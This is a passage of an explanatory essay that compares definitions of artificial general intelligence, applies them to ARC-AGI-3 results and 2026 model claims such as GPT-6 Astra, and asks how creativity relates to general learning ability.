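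The current version measures efficiency more directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes interactive games without instructions, in which the scorer counts every action a player takes on first exposure, including those spent working out the rules. The score for a level depends on the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human baseline. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 is half as efficient and gets 25 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It reports a top score of 99.9 per cent for Astra.

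Counting actions captures only the experience that a system gains during the test. Chollet's formula would also count the relevant information the system absorbed in months of training beforehand. Restricting the games to core knowledge is meant to make that information less useful, but doesn't measure it. Aguilera Briones also warns that the ARC tests may measure an aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet established whether success on ARC predicted success at anything else, and he called his hopes for it highly speculative.

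### Adapting with too little knowledge

A real learner rarely has the time or information to find the best answer. Pei Wang includes this limit in his definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes his 2019 version, which defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains what "insufficient" means here. The system must be finite, with limited memory and processing time. It must be open, so its designers do not fix the content of its tasks in advance, and it must work in real time. A calculator adding two numbers has all the knowledge and time it needs, so its success would not show intelligence. A new waiter on a busy night has too little of both, and has to use what he learned on past shifts to decide which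 table can wait.

Wang treats adaptation as more a matter of effort than of outcome, since a system can make the best use of what it knows and still fail. Legg and Hutter partly agree. They imagine a player who is offered twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and keeps each note by answering "yes". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who gives it in that round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might answer "no" and survive, but only by luck.

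Legg and Hutter reject the condition about resources. They argue that the definition need not mention resource limits if they are unavoidable, and that if they are avoidable, a machine with unlimited computing power would still be intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

The rat example is a good objection to dividing intelligence by brain size, but Wang treats scarcity as a condition of the problem, not a divisor. His condition is also more useful to engineers designing a system that must decide what to ignore, since AIXI considers every computable environment and so gives them little help. However, Wang's definition provides no score, and when a system fails, its effort is hard to judge from outside.

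### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's idea of adaptation with limited resources. He argues that Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both wrongly treat intelligence as a property of software alone. A program can affect the world only through hardware, and the environment determines whether it succeeds. If a program steers a wheeled robot well and its owner replaces the wheels with legs, the robot falls over, although the program has not changed. Bennett thinks it is pointless to make claims about the software without considering the rest of the system.

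Bennett also writes that both measures equate simplicity with generality. This seems only half right about Chollet. His measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, but his example of points on a line illustrates how the simplest rule can fail to generalise. Bennett prefers the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that rules out least while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak hypotheses improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing short ones. Binary arithmetic is a narrow test, but the result supports the claim that being short is different from being general.

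Bennett defines system A as more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and more. The comparison includes hardware and environment. He also counts how much data and energy a system needs to adapt. Comparing systems by the tasks they can complete avoids arbitrary weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, if one system can translate but not cook, and another can cook but not translate, neither is more adaptable.

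Bennett sets the threshold for AGI at a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which is a high threshold because most people are not scientists. This "artificial scientist" would have to set priorities, plan, and carry out useful experiments. It would need motives, a grasp of cause and effect, and a way to balance exploring against using what it already knows. Of all these definitions, Bennett's comes closest to requiring self-directed learning, because a scientist who chooses an experiment is choosing what data to learn from. Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, as Aguilera Briones observes.

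### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (February 2026), including the prominent neural network researcher Yann LeCun, proposed that the field give up AGI as its goal. They would replace it with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills. They argue that a definition based on doing tasks requires an endless list of tests, whereas one based on learning has an obvious measure.

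Like Majumdar, Goldfeder and colleagues object that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, so they find walking easy and chess hard, although chess is much easier than walking for a computer. A program that isn't especially hard to write easily beats Magnus Carlsen, who is often considered the greatest chess player in history. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that any definition of AGI that uses people as its standard is inconsistent, including Chollet's, since he himself says that people are general only "in a limited sense".

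LeCun had made a similar argument in public two months earlier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general architecture can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain approximates such an architecture. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

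They are right about that, but a better reply does not depend on unlimited time. "General" can mean broad. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) uses the word this way, to describe a system that can achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Chollet compares this kind of generality to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the savanna, yet they can swim across lakes and climb Everest. They could not survive on Venus, but that does not mean fitness is a myth. Minds have similar limits. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but much worse at finding the longest one.

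The sliver also matters less than it sounds. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules for answering a yes-or-no question about them. Nearly all of these rules are useless, patternless lists of answers that no learner could work out from a sample. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their own definition by requiring "utility", a term they deliberately leave undefined. Their definition therefore relies on a restricted range of tasks, which they criticise in other definitions. The example of Carlsen concerns how well people play one game, so it does not affect the breadth of what people can learn, which includes chess, plumbing and medicine.

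They object to universal intelligence because strong ability in every computable environment is not feasible with finite resources. But the formula doesn't set a level that an agent must reach. It gives any agent a score.

The positive proposal is more convincing. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one model should both fold proteins and fold laundry, because a specialist will usually do each job better. This is plausible and compatible with a general learner. A system that could quickly adapt to either job would have a broad ability to learn, and it would produce the specialists. Chollet similarly distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it generates. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that SAI is closest to his definition, though they object to his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

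How fast a program learns, however, depends on whether speed is measured by time or by amount of practice. A program that runs thousands of practice games at once might master a new game in an afternoon, faster than any person, but only after playing more games than a person could in a lifetime.

### What happens to built-in knowledge

None of these definitions requires a learner to start blank, but they treat prior knowledge very differently. Universal intelligence does not depend on where an agent's competence came from. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well. Leike and Hutter show that when distant rewards count for little, a table of AIXI's actions in every possible situation up to some point in time would score almost as well as AIXI, even though it merely looks up its answers. Starting blank does not in itself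 raise an agent's score on this measure and can lower it, because the agent may miss rewards while it is still learning how its environment works.

Chollet's measure discounts built-in knowledge but does not forbid it. The measure adds priors and experience together, so an engineer can raise the score by supplying a fifth of the solution if this saves the system half a solution's worth of experience and the generalisation difficulty stays about the same. Chollet thinks the blank slate is probably a mistaken picture of the human mind, and he recommends building core knowledge into general AI systems. He also separates knowledge about the world from inborn strategies for learning, which he sees no reason to correct for because he regards them as part of the intelligence he wants to measure.

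Under Wang's condition of openness, designers can't fix the content of the tasks in advance, but they can build in a way of reasoning. His system, NARS, has a built-in logic designed for drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence. Bennett goes further and holds that any body biases a system in some way, which would make a completely blank start impossible.

SAI is the most favourable to prior knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that fast adaptation requires strong assumptions about the world, which a system could acquire by training on large amounts of unlabelled data. Their measure doesn't account for what a system knew beforehand, so two systems that learn to read X-rays in a week get the same score, even if one had already studied medical textbooks.

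## Do the systems of 2026 meet these definitions?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier, he had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

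OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he said it was "sort of" here. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh agreed with Altman's description but said that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

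The AGI Society, an association for researchers in the field, published a comparison on September 10. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's conversation test to the coffee test. Many of the comparisons were inconclusive because nobody had given Astra the test. For Turing's test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced the same week, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

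The best evidence for the claim came from the newest version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, because it measures learning on unfamiliar tasks and compares the results with people's.

### A game without instructions

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that on each turn an AI player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a list of the actions it may take. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and nothing in the grid identifies the objects.

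In an invented example, the grid shows a blue square, some grey bars and a yellow ring. The player tries the first action and the blue square moves up, so the square is probably the piece to move. The player repeats the action and the square stops against a grey bar, so the bars are probably walls. When the square reaches the ring, a new level appears, which suggests that the ring was the goal. In the new level, a red block surrounds the ring, and the player has to find out what removes it. All of these actions count towards the score.

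ARC Prize set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. Scoring 100 per cent requires matching the baseline on every level of every game, which most people don't do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

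The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize keeps hidden. Its sources are ARC Prize's report on Astra, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the December 4 results, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
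| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, the September Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that the best models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they work it out, to use about as many actions as a person.

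Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose, but over a longer period. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best competition score of 24 per cent, and ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6 per cent for the leading commercial model in December 2025. A year later, four competition teams scored above 85 per cent, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent.

### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software around a model. It sets which tools the model can use, what information carries over between requests and how long conversations are managed (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). This matters a great deal in a game because each move is a separate request, and the only information a language model has about earlier moves is the text the harness gives it.

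In July the official harness gave GPT-5.6 Sol a record of its past moves with brief notes, but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh on each turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

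ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of setup. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

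Constantin is right that the widely quoted jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent compares two different setups. But the headline goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model, because the model also improved a lot. Settings of the same kind as those behind the 99.9 per cent score got Sol only to 38.3 per cent, and on games that anyone can practise. In the standard harness, which gives a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

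The adapter seems the fairer setup for comparing Astra with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier and didn't have to reconstruct it from notes. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. It is reasonable to want this from a machine that will often have to rely on notes, but it is a harder task than the one the people faced.

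Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95 per cent on the public games, although they reran its weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. NVIDIA (2026) similarly raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent. In these cases engineers supplied part of the method of discovery, which would count among the system's priors under Chollet's definition. According to The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. On that principle, Astra's 99.9 per cent is good evidence about Astra itself, while Sol's 95 per cent also reflects the work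 of the engineers who built its harness.

### Is this learning?

None of these scores required a change to the model's weights during a game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the clearest description, of an ARC Prize entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The competition required teams to run their systems offline on limited hardware, and this entry used an open model on a single graphics card. The system tries a short batch of actions to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, failed guesses and reusable scripts in files. The files outlast the model's working text, so the system can continue from where it stopped. In one version, reinforcement learning had adjusted the weights, but never on the test games.

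Astra's notes had a similar function. ARC Prize found that Astra developed its own algebraic shorthand, in which one line might record the turn number and the player's coordinates, direction and inventory. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra built tools as it needed them. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where patrols would move, and it checked the predictions against what happened.

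This can reasonably be called learning, because the system cannot predict what an action will do at the start of a game but can after twenty actions, as a result of what happened in those twenty. Chollet's definition measures the skill a system gains relative to its experience, regardless of where in the machine that skill is stored. People also learn partly by writing things down, and a chemist's findings still count when they are recorded in a notebook.

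The first of two objections is that the system does not retain what it learns. When the game ends, its weights are unchanged, and unless someone saves the files, the hundredth game starts where the first did. A person who had played a hundred puzzle games would be better at them. The objection is correct about retention, but someone with severe amnesia who works out a new card game in an evening has still learned it that evening. It still matters for definitions that require lasting memory, such as the one from Hendrycks and colleagues.

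The second objection is harder to answer. The model makes its first move after an enormous amount of training, first on human text and then by reinforcement learning on tasks its developers chose. Some of what looks like discovery may therefore be recognition. A player who has read about thousands of games will soon suspect that a shrinking bar shows how much energy is left. As ARC Prize (2026) says, hidden games can't be memorised, but a company can still train on games of the same kind. The action count excludes all this earlier experience.

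Systems with much less prior knowledge give some idea of how much that knowledge is worth. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from random weights in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. The training took place at test time and included the examples from the test puzzles, but not their answers, so in this case the weights did learn from the test. The network solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. These systems score far below the winners but start with far less prior knowledge, so a measure that properly subtracted that knowledge might narrow the gap.

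Astra learns new games quickly, but it starts out far from a blank slate. This meets part of Chollet's definition, and the rest has not been measured.

### Outside the games

ARC Prize declined to call the result AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require systems to come up with new ideas as well as discover existing rules.

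Astra did less well on tasks that resemble office work. The AGI Society lists its score as 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but 59.3 on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 on AutomationBench, both of which involve long professional tasks. These figures suggest that Astra is unreliable at such work. They don't show that it is worse than people, because that would require knowing what percentage of the tasks an experienced office worker would complete. OpenAI has a test that makes this comparison, called GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that it published no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI therefore announced the AGI era without the figure most relevant to its own definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work.

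On the day of the release, Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model looked impressive and that several reports suggested a real advance. He felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games, which he had long argued AI would need to do. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He called all of this very tentative. He also challenged Astra to attempt the ten tasks in a bet he had made in December 2024.

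The other party to the bet is Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage would give $20,000. gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the list, which in shortened form is:

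1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
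8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly direct evidence on the fourth, although its games are much smaller than commercial ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth.

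But this is a strange threshold for general intelligence. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that did all seven of the others would still fail, as would almost everyone who has ever lived. The bet is therefore a poor test of whether AI has the breadth of an ordinary adult, although it is a good test of whether AI can match the best human specialists.

At the other extreme, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that current AI was already generally intelligent. A month later, the best models scored about half a per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That score is compatible with their claim if generality means the range of things a system can already do, but not if it means how efficiently a system learns. Under the second definition, the case for AGI would have been much stronger in September than in February.

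### Definitions and verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to Astra and its closest rivals. "Open" means that the published results do not settle the matter.

| Definition | Evidence in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No GDPval result for Astra; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Open |
| High-level machine intelligence: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Unreliable on long office tasks, and the standard includes physical work | No |
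| Morris and colleagues, level 1 ("emerging") | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, level 2 ("competent") | Strong on many mental tasks, including learning new games; no full comparison with skilled adults | Open, and plausible |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | Requires the same tests on a large sample of people | Open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories; saved files might earn some of those points | Probably not |
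| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no pass mark | None possible |
| Chollet: skill gained for given priors and experience | Very efficient within a game; nobody has measured the priors | High on experience, unknown overall |
| ARC Prize: any skill a person can acquire, as efficiently | Met in one family of small games | Open; ARC Prize does not claim it |
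| Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time | The games withhold knowledge, but they wait for each move, so they don't test time pressure | Partly, with no pass mark |
| Bennett: adapts as generally as a human scientist | Designs and runs small experiments inside games | Not shown |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: adapts to exceed people at any task they can do | Exceeds the typical player in unfamiliar games | Not shown |
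| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Partial evidence on games and on formal proofs | Not yet |

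## Is creativity the same thing as general learning ability?

Most of the definitions applied to Astra are based on whether a system can do or learn things that people can already do, so a system could meet them without producing anything new. Some researchers think such a system would not be generally intelligent, because in their view originality separates a mind from a machine that follows instructions.

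### What counts as creative

Creativity means producing things that are both original and valuable. The psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger (2012) called this the standard definition, and its earliest version dates from 1953. It excludes a random string of letters, which is original but worthless, and a photocopied map, which is useful but not original. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden adds that a creative idea must be surprising.

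Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative, or psychologically creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is H-creative, or historically creative, if nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is P-creative, and Shakespeare's was H-creative as well, assuming he didn't borrow it.

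If two people go through the same thought process, both could be P-creative, but only the earlier one would be H-creative. A definition of general intelligence is supposed to describe a system and not its place in history, so P-creativity is more relevant. H-creativity is still useful as evidence, because nobody can copy an idea that doesn't yet exist.

Boden also describes three ways of producing new ideas:

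- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or theory. A street artist who draws a new caricature in a familiar style is exploring.
- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules of the style or theory. Chemists had thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring.

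The boundary between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial change to the rules allows something that was impossible before. Boden thinks that even the most eminent artists and scientists spend nearly all their time exploring. A test of general intelligence that required transformation would therefore exclude most professional creative work.

### Can a machine originate anything?

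In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied that Lovelace was describing the evidence available to her, which concerned one machine. He added that this machine was in principle a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, including any that could originate things. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher. He answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", by saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought people believed machines could not surprise them because they assumed that anyone who knows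 a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar to turn a question about originating into one about surprise. This criticism is fair, and Turing's own paper contains a good counterexample. He wrote a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies. Every reply would be surprising without being an invention. Turing's point about teachers is stronger because it holds people to the same standard. If having been taught rules disqualifies a machine from originating anything, it also disqualifies a composer who has studied harmony.

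Turing then compared minds to nuclear piles. In a pile below the critical size, a disturbance dies away. He thought most human minds were similar, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them. A few minds are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. If he was right about human minds, a definition of general intelligence that required this much originality would exclude most people.

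In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test. An artificial agent passes if its human designer cannot explain how it produced its output. According to Vice, the output must also not be a hardware fluke, and the agent must be able to repeat the process that produced it. Mark Riedl, who devised a later version called Lovelace 2.0, argues in New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014) that the Turing test is too easy and that creativity should be the benchmark of humanlike intelligence.

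The difficulty with the 2001 test is that its result depends on how much the designers understand. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes researchers at the University of Sussex who were using artificial evolution, a process of random variation and selection, to produce an oscillating electronic circuit. They got a primitive radio receiver instead, which picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. They later worked out the causes, which included a soldering iron left plugged in. Leaving aside whether this was a fluke, the same circuit would have passed the test when it first appeared and failed once the researchers had explained it.

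Neural networks raise the opposite problem, because nobody can trace exactly how billions of weights produce a particular sentence. On a loose reading of the test, even a dull sentence would pass. Bringsjord rejects that reading. *Thinking Machines?* (Mind Matters, 2020) answers the question of whether deep learning has passed by saying that surprising results do not amount to creativity. But if a general account of the network and its training is a sufficient explanation, perhaps nothing a network produces could pass. The AGI Society includes the test in its comparison for Astra, but cites only evidence from earlier GPT models.

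### Intelligence as the creation of explanations

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Creative blocks* (2012), an essay for *Aeon Magazine*, that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are conjectures. The introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) summarises the idea by saying that people can test a theory against evidence but cannot derive it from evidence.

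A harbour master with enough old tide tables can predict the next high tide, but the idea that the moon pulls on the sea is not in the tables. Somebody had to think of it before anyone could test it against them. On Deutsch's view, a system that only extrapolates from data, or only repeats whatever earned a reward, will never become generally intelligent. He complained that computer scientists were still trying to produce human-like thought "on essentially behaviourist lines". He also argued that programmers cannot specify the ability to create explanations the way they specify other functions, because they can say in advance what a correctly sorted list looks like but not what a new explanation should contain.

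Deutsch is right that the explanation isn't in the tables, but training on data and rewards could still produce a system that makes conjectures. When Astra plays an unfamiliar game, it guesses a rule and acts to test it. These guesses are small explanations, new to the system even if not to the world, and they come from a model trained in roughly the way Deutsch dismissed. His claim that AGI research had made no progress in six decades was also too strong. The forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objects that probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, were already an important advance.

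### Cases that come apart

Evolution is the clearest case of invention without general learning. Boden calls it "hugely creative", and it produced the first light sensors and later much better ones. But it works by keeping whatever helps organisms reproduce in their surroundings, so it can't be applied to an arbitrary problem such as learning chess.

Some programs are original within a single activity. Deep Blue played a combination so unlike a computer's that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, accused its makers of cheating. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 is a similar case in Go. The painter Harold Cohen described himself as a first-class colourist but called AARON, the drawing program he wrote, "world-class". None of these programs could learn an unrelated subject.

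Conversely, a capable student might master law, chemistry and Portuguese but never add anything to them. Most people would call her generally intelligent, so general intelligence doesn't seem to require H-creativity. Her case is weaker evidence that it doesn't require P-creativity. To follow a proof, she has to fill in steps that the textbook skips, and in an exam she may have to find a method that nobody has shown her. If she could only repeat what she had read, she would be a poor learner by Chollet's standard.

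### What human test scores show

If creativity and general intelligence were the same ability, people who score well on tests of one should also score well on tests of the other. Psychologists usually test creative potential through divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. A typical test asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a newspaper. Scorers may count the ideas, a measure called fluency, or rate their originality.

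In 2005 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, here about 3 per cent. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig and colleagues, 2021) analysed 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found an average of 0.25, or about 6 per cent. The average was higher because it was corrected for unreliable tests, not because the results themselves had changed.

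The correlation between intelligence and creativity depends heavily on the test. Gerwig and colleagues found higher correlations, up to 0.37, under some conditions, such as when testers told people to be creative and scored originality. They found no significant correlation when testers presented the tasks as a game. Frith and colleagues, in *Intelligence and creativity share common cognitive and neural basis*, estimated a correlation of 0.63 in 186 young adults, using a statistical model that separates ability from measurement error. Miroshnik, Forthmann and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.47 between divergent thinking and the ability to retrieve things from memory, which suggests that these tests partly measure efficient recall.

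Listing uses for a newspaper is also very different from writing a novel. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence test scores and people's actual creative achievements across 30 studies. The correlation was stronger for science than for the arts.

A popular theory holds that intelligence helps creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. It grew out of a different claim by the psychologist J. P. Guilford, that a high IQ is almost necessary for divergent thinking but not sufficient. If Guilford was right, people with low IQs should all have low creativity scores, while people with high IQs should have scores ranging from low to high. That pattern doesn't require a sudden change at any particular IQ, and Guilford found none.

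Later evidence mostly agrees with him. Kim's correlations were 0.24 below an IQ of 120 and 0.20 above it, too close to count as different. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, used three statistical methods to look for a threshold in two groups of more than 400 people. They found none and recommended abandoning the idea. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, tested 9,358 students in Hong Kong and found no break at 120 either, but they did find one near 102. Each extra IQ point was associated with about 0.10 more ideas below that break and 0.03 more above it. But a model with this break fitted only slightly better than a straight line. The average IQ in the sample was about 120, so relatively few students were below the break, and the test counted ideas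 without rating their originality.

Intelligence and creativity are therefore related in people, but the tests don't measure the same thing. Like factor analysis, these correlations reflect only how people differ, so they cannot show what would happen to a machine that learned without a human memory, a language or some sense of what makes an idea good.

### A generator and a judge

Learning, in the sense of adjusting weights to fit examples, starts with existing examples, such as a list of flats and their prices. An inventor has to produce something that is not among the examples and decide whether it is worth keeping. This requires a generator to propose candidates and a judge to assess them.

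Early creative programs show how separate creativity and general learning ability can be. Boden points out that a computer can combine ideas forever, but that it is hard to get interesting combinations. The joke program JAPE produced riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." Its programmers gave it a network of over 30,000 units linked by meaning, sound and spelling, and wrote rules for what makes each type of joke acceptable. The artist Karl Sims built a program that produced images by randomly changing its own image-making code. A person had to choose which images survived, because Sims did not know what visual qualities to tell the program to favour.

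The BACON programs rediscovered Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from historical data. Their results were easier to evaluate, because a formula can be checked against the measurements. But their programmers had told them to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Boden suggests that the original scientists' greatest achievement may have been to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all. BACON could not have asked that question, because it could generate only formulas.

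Suppose a program's generator proposes 10,000 molecules, one of which would make a good drug, and its judge approves 90 per cent of good molecules and 1 per cent of bad ones. The judge will approve about 100 bad molecules and probably the good one, so fewer than one in a hundred approved molecules will be good. Cutting the judge's error rate on bad molecules to 0.01 per cent would raise that share to nearly half. So would improving the generator so that one in a hundred of the molecules it proposes is good. Learning can help with both, since a program that has studied known drugs should propose fewer bad molecules and recognise more of the good ones.

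### Is it all search?

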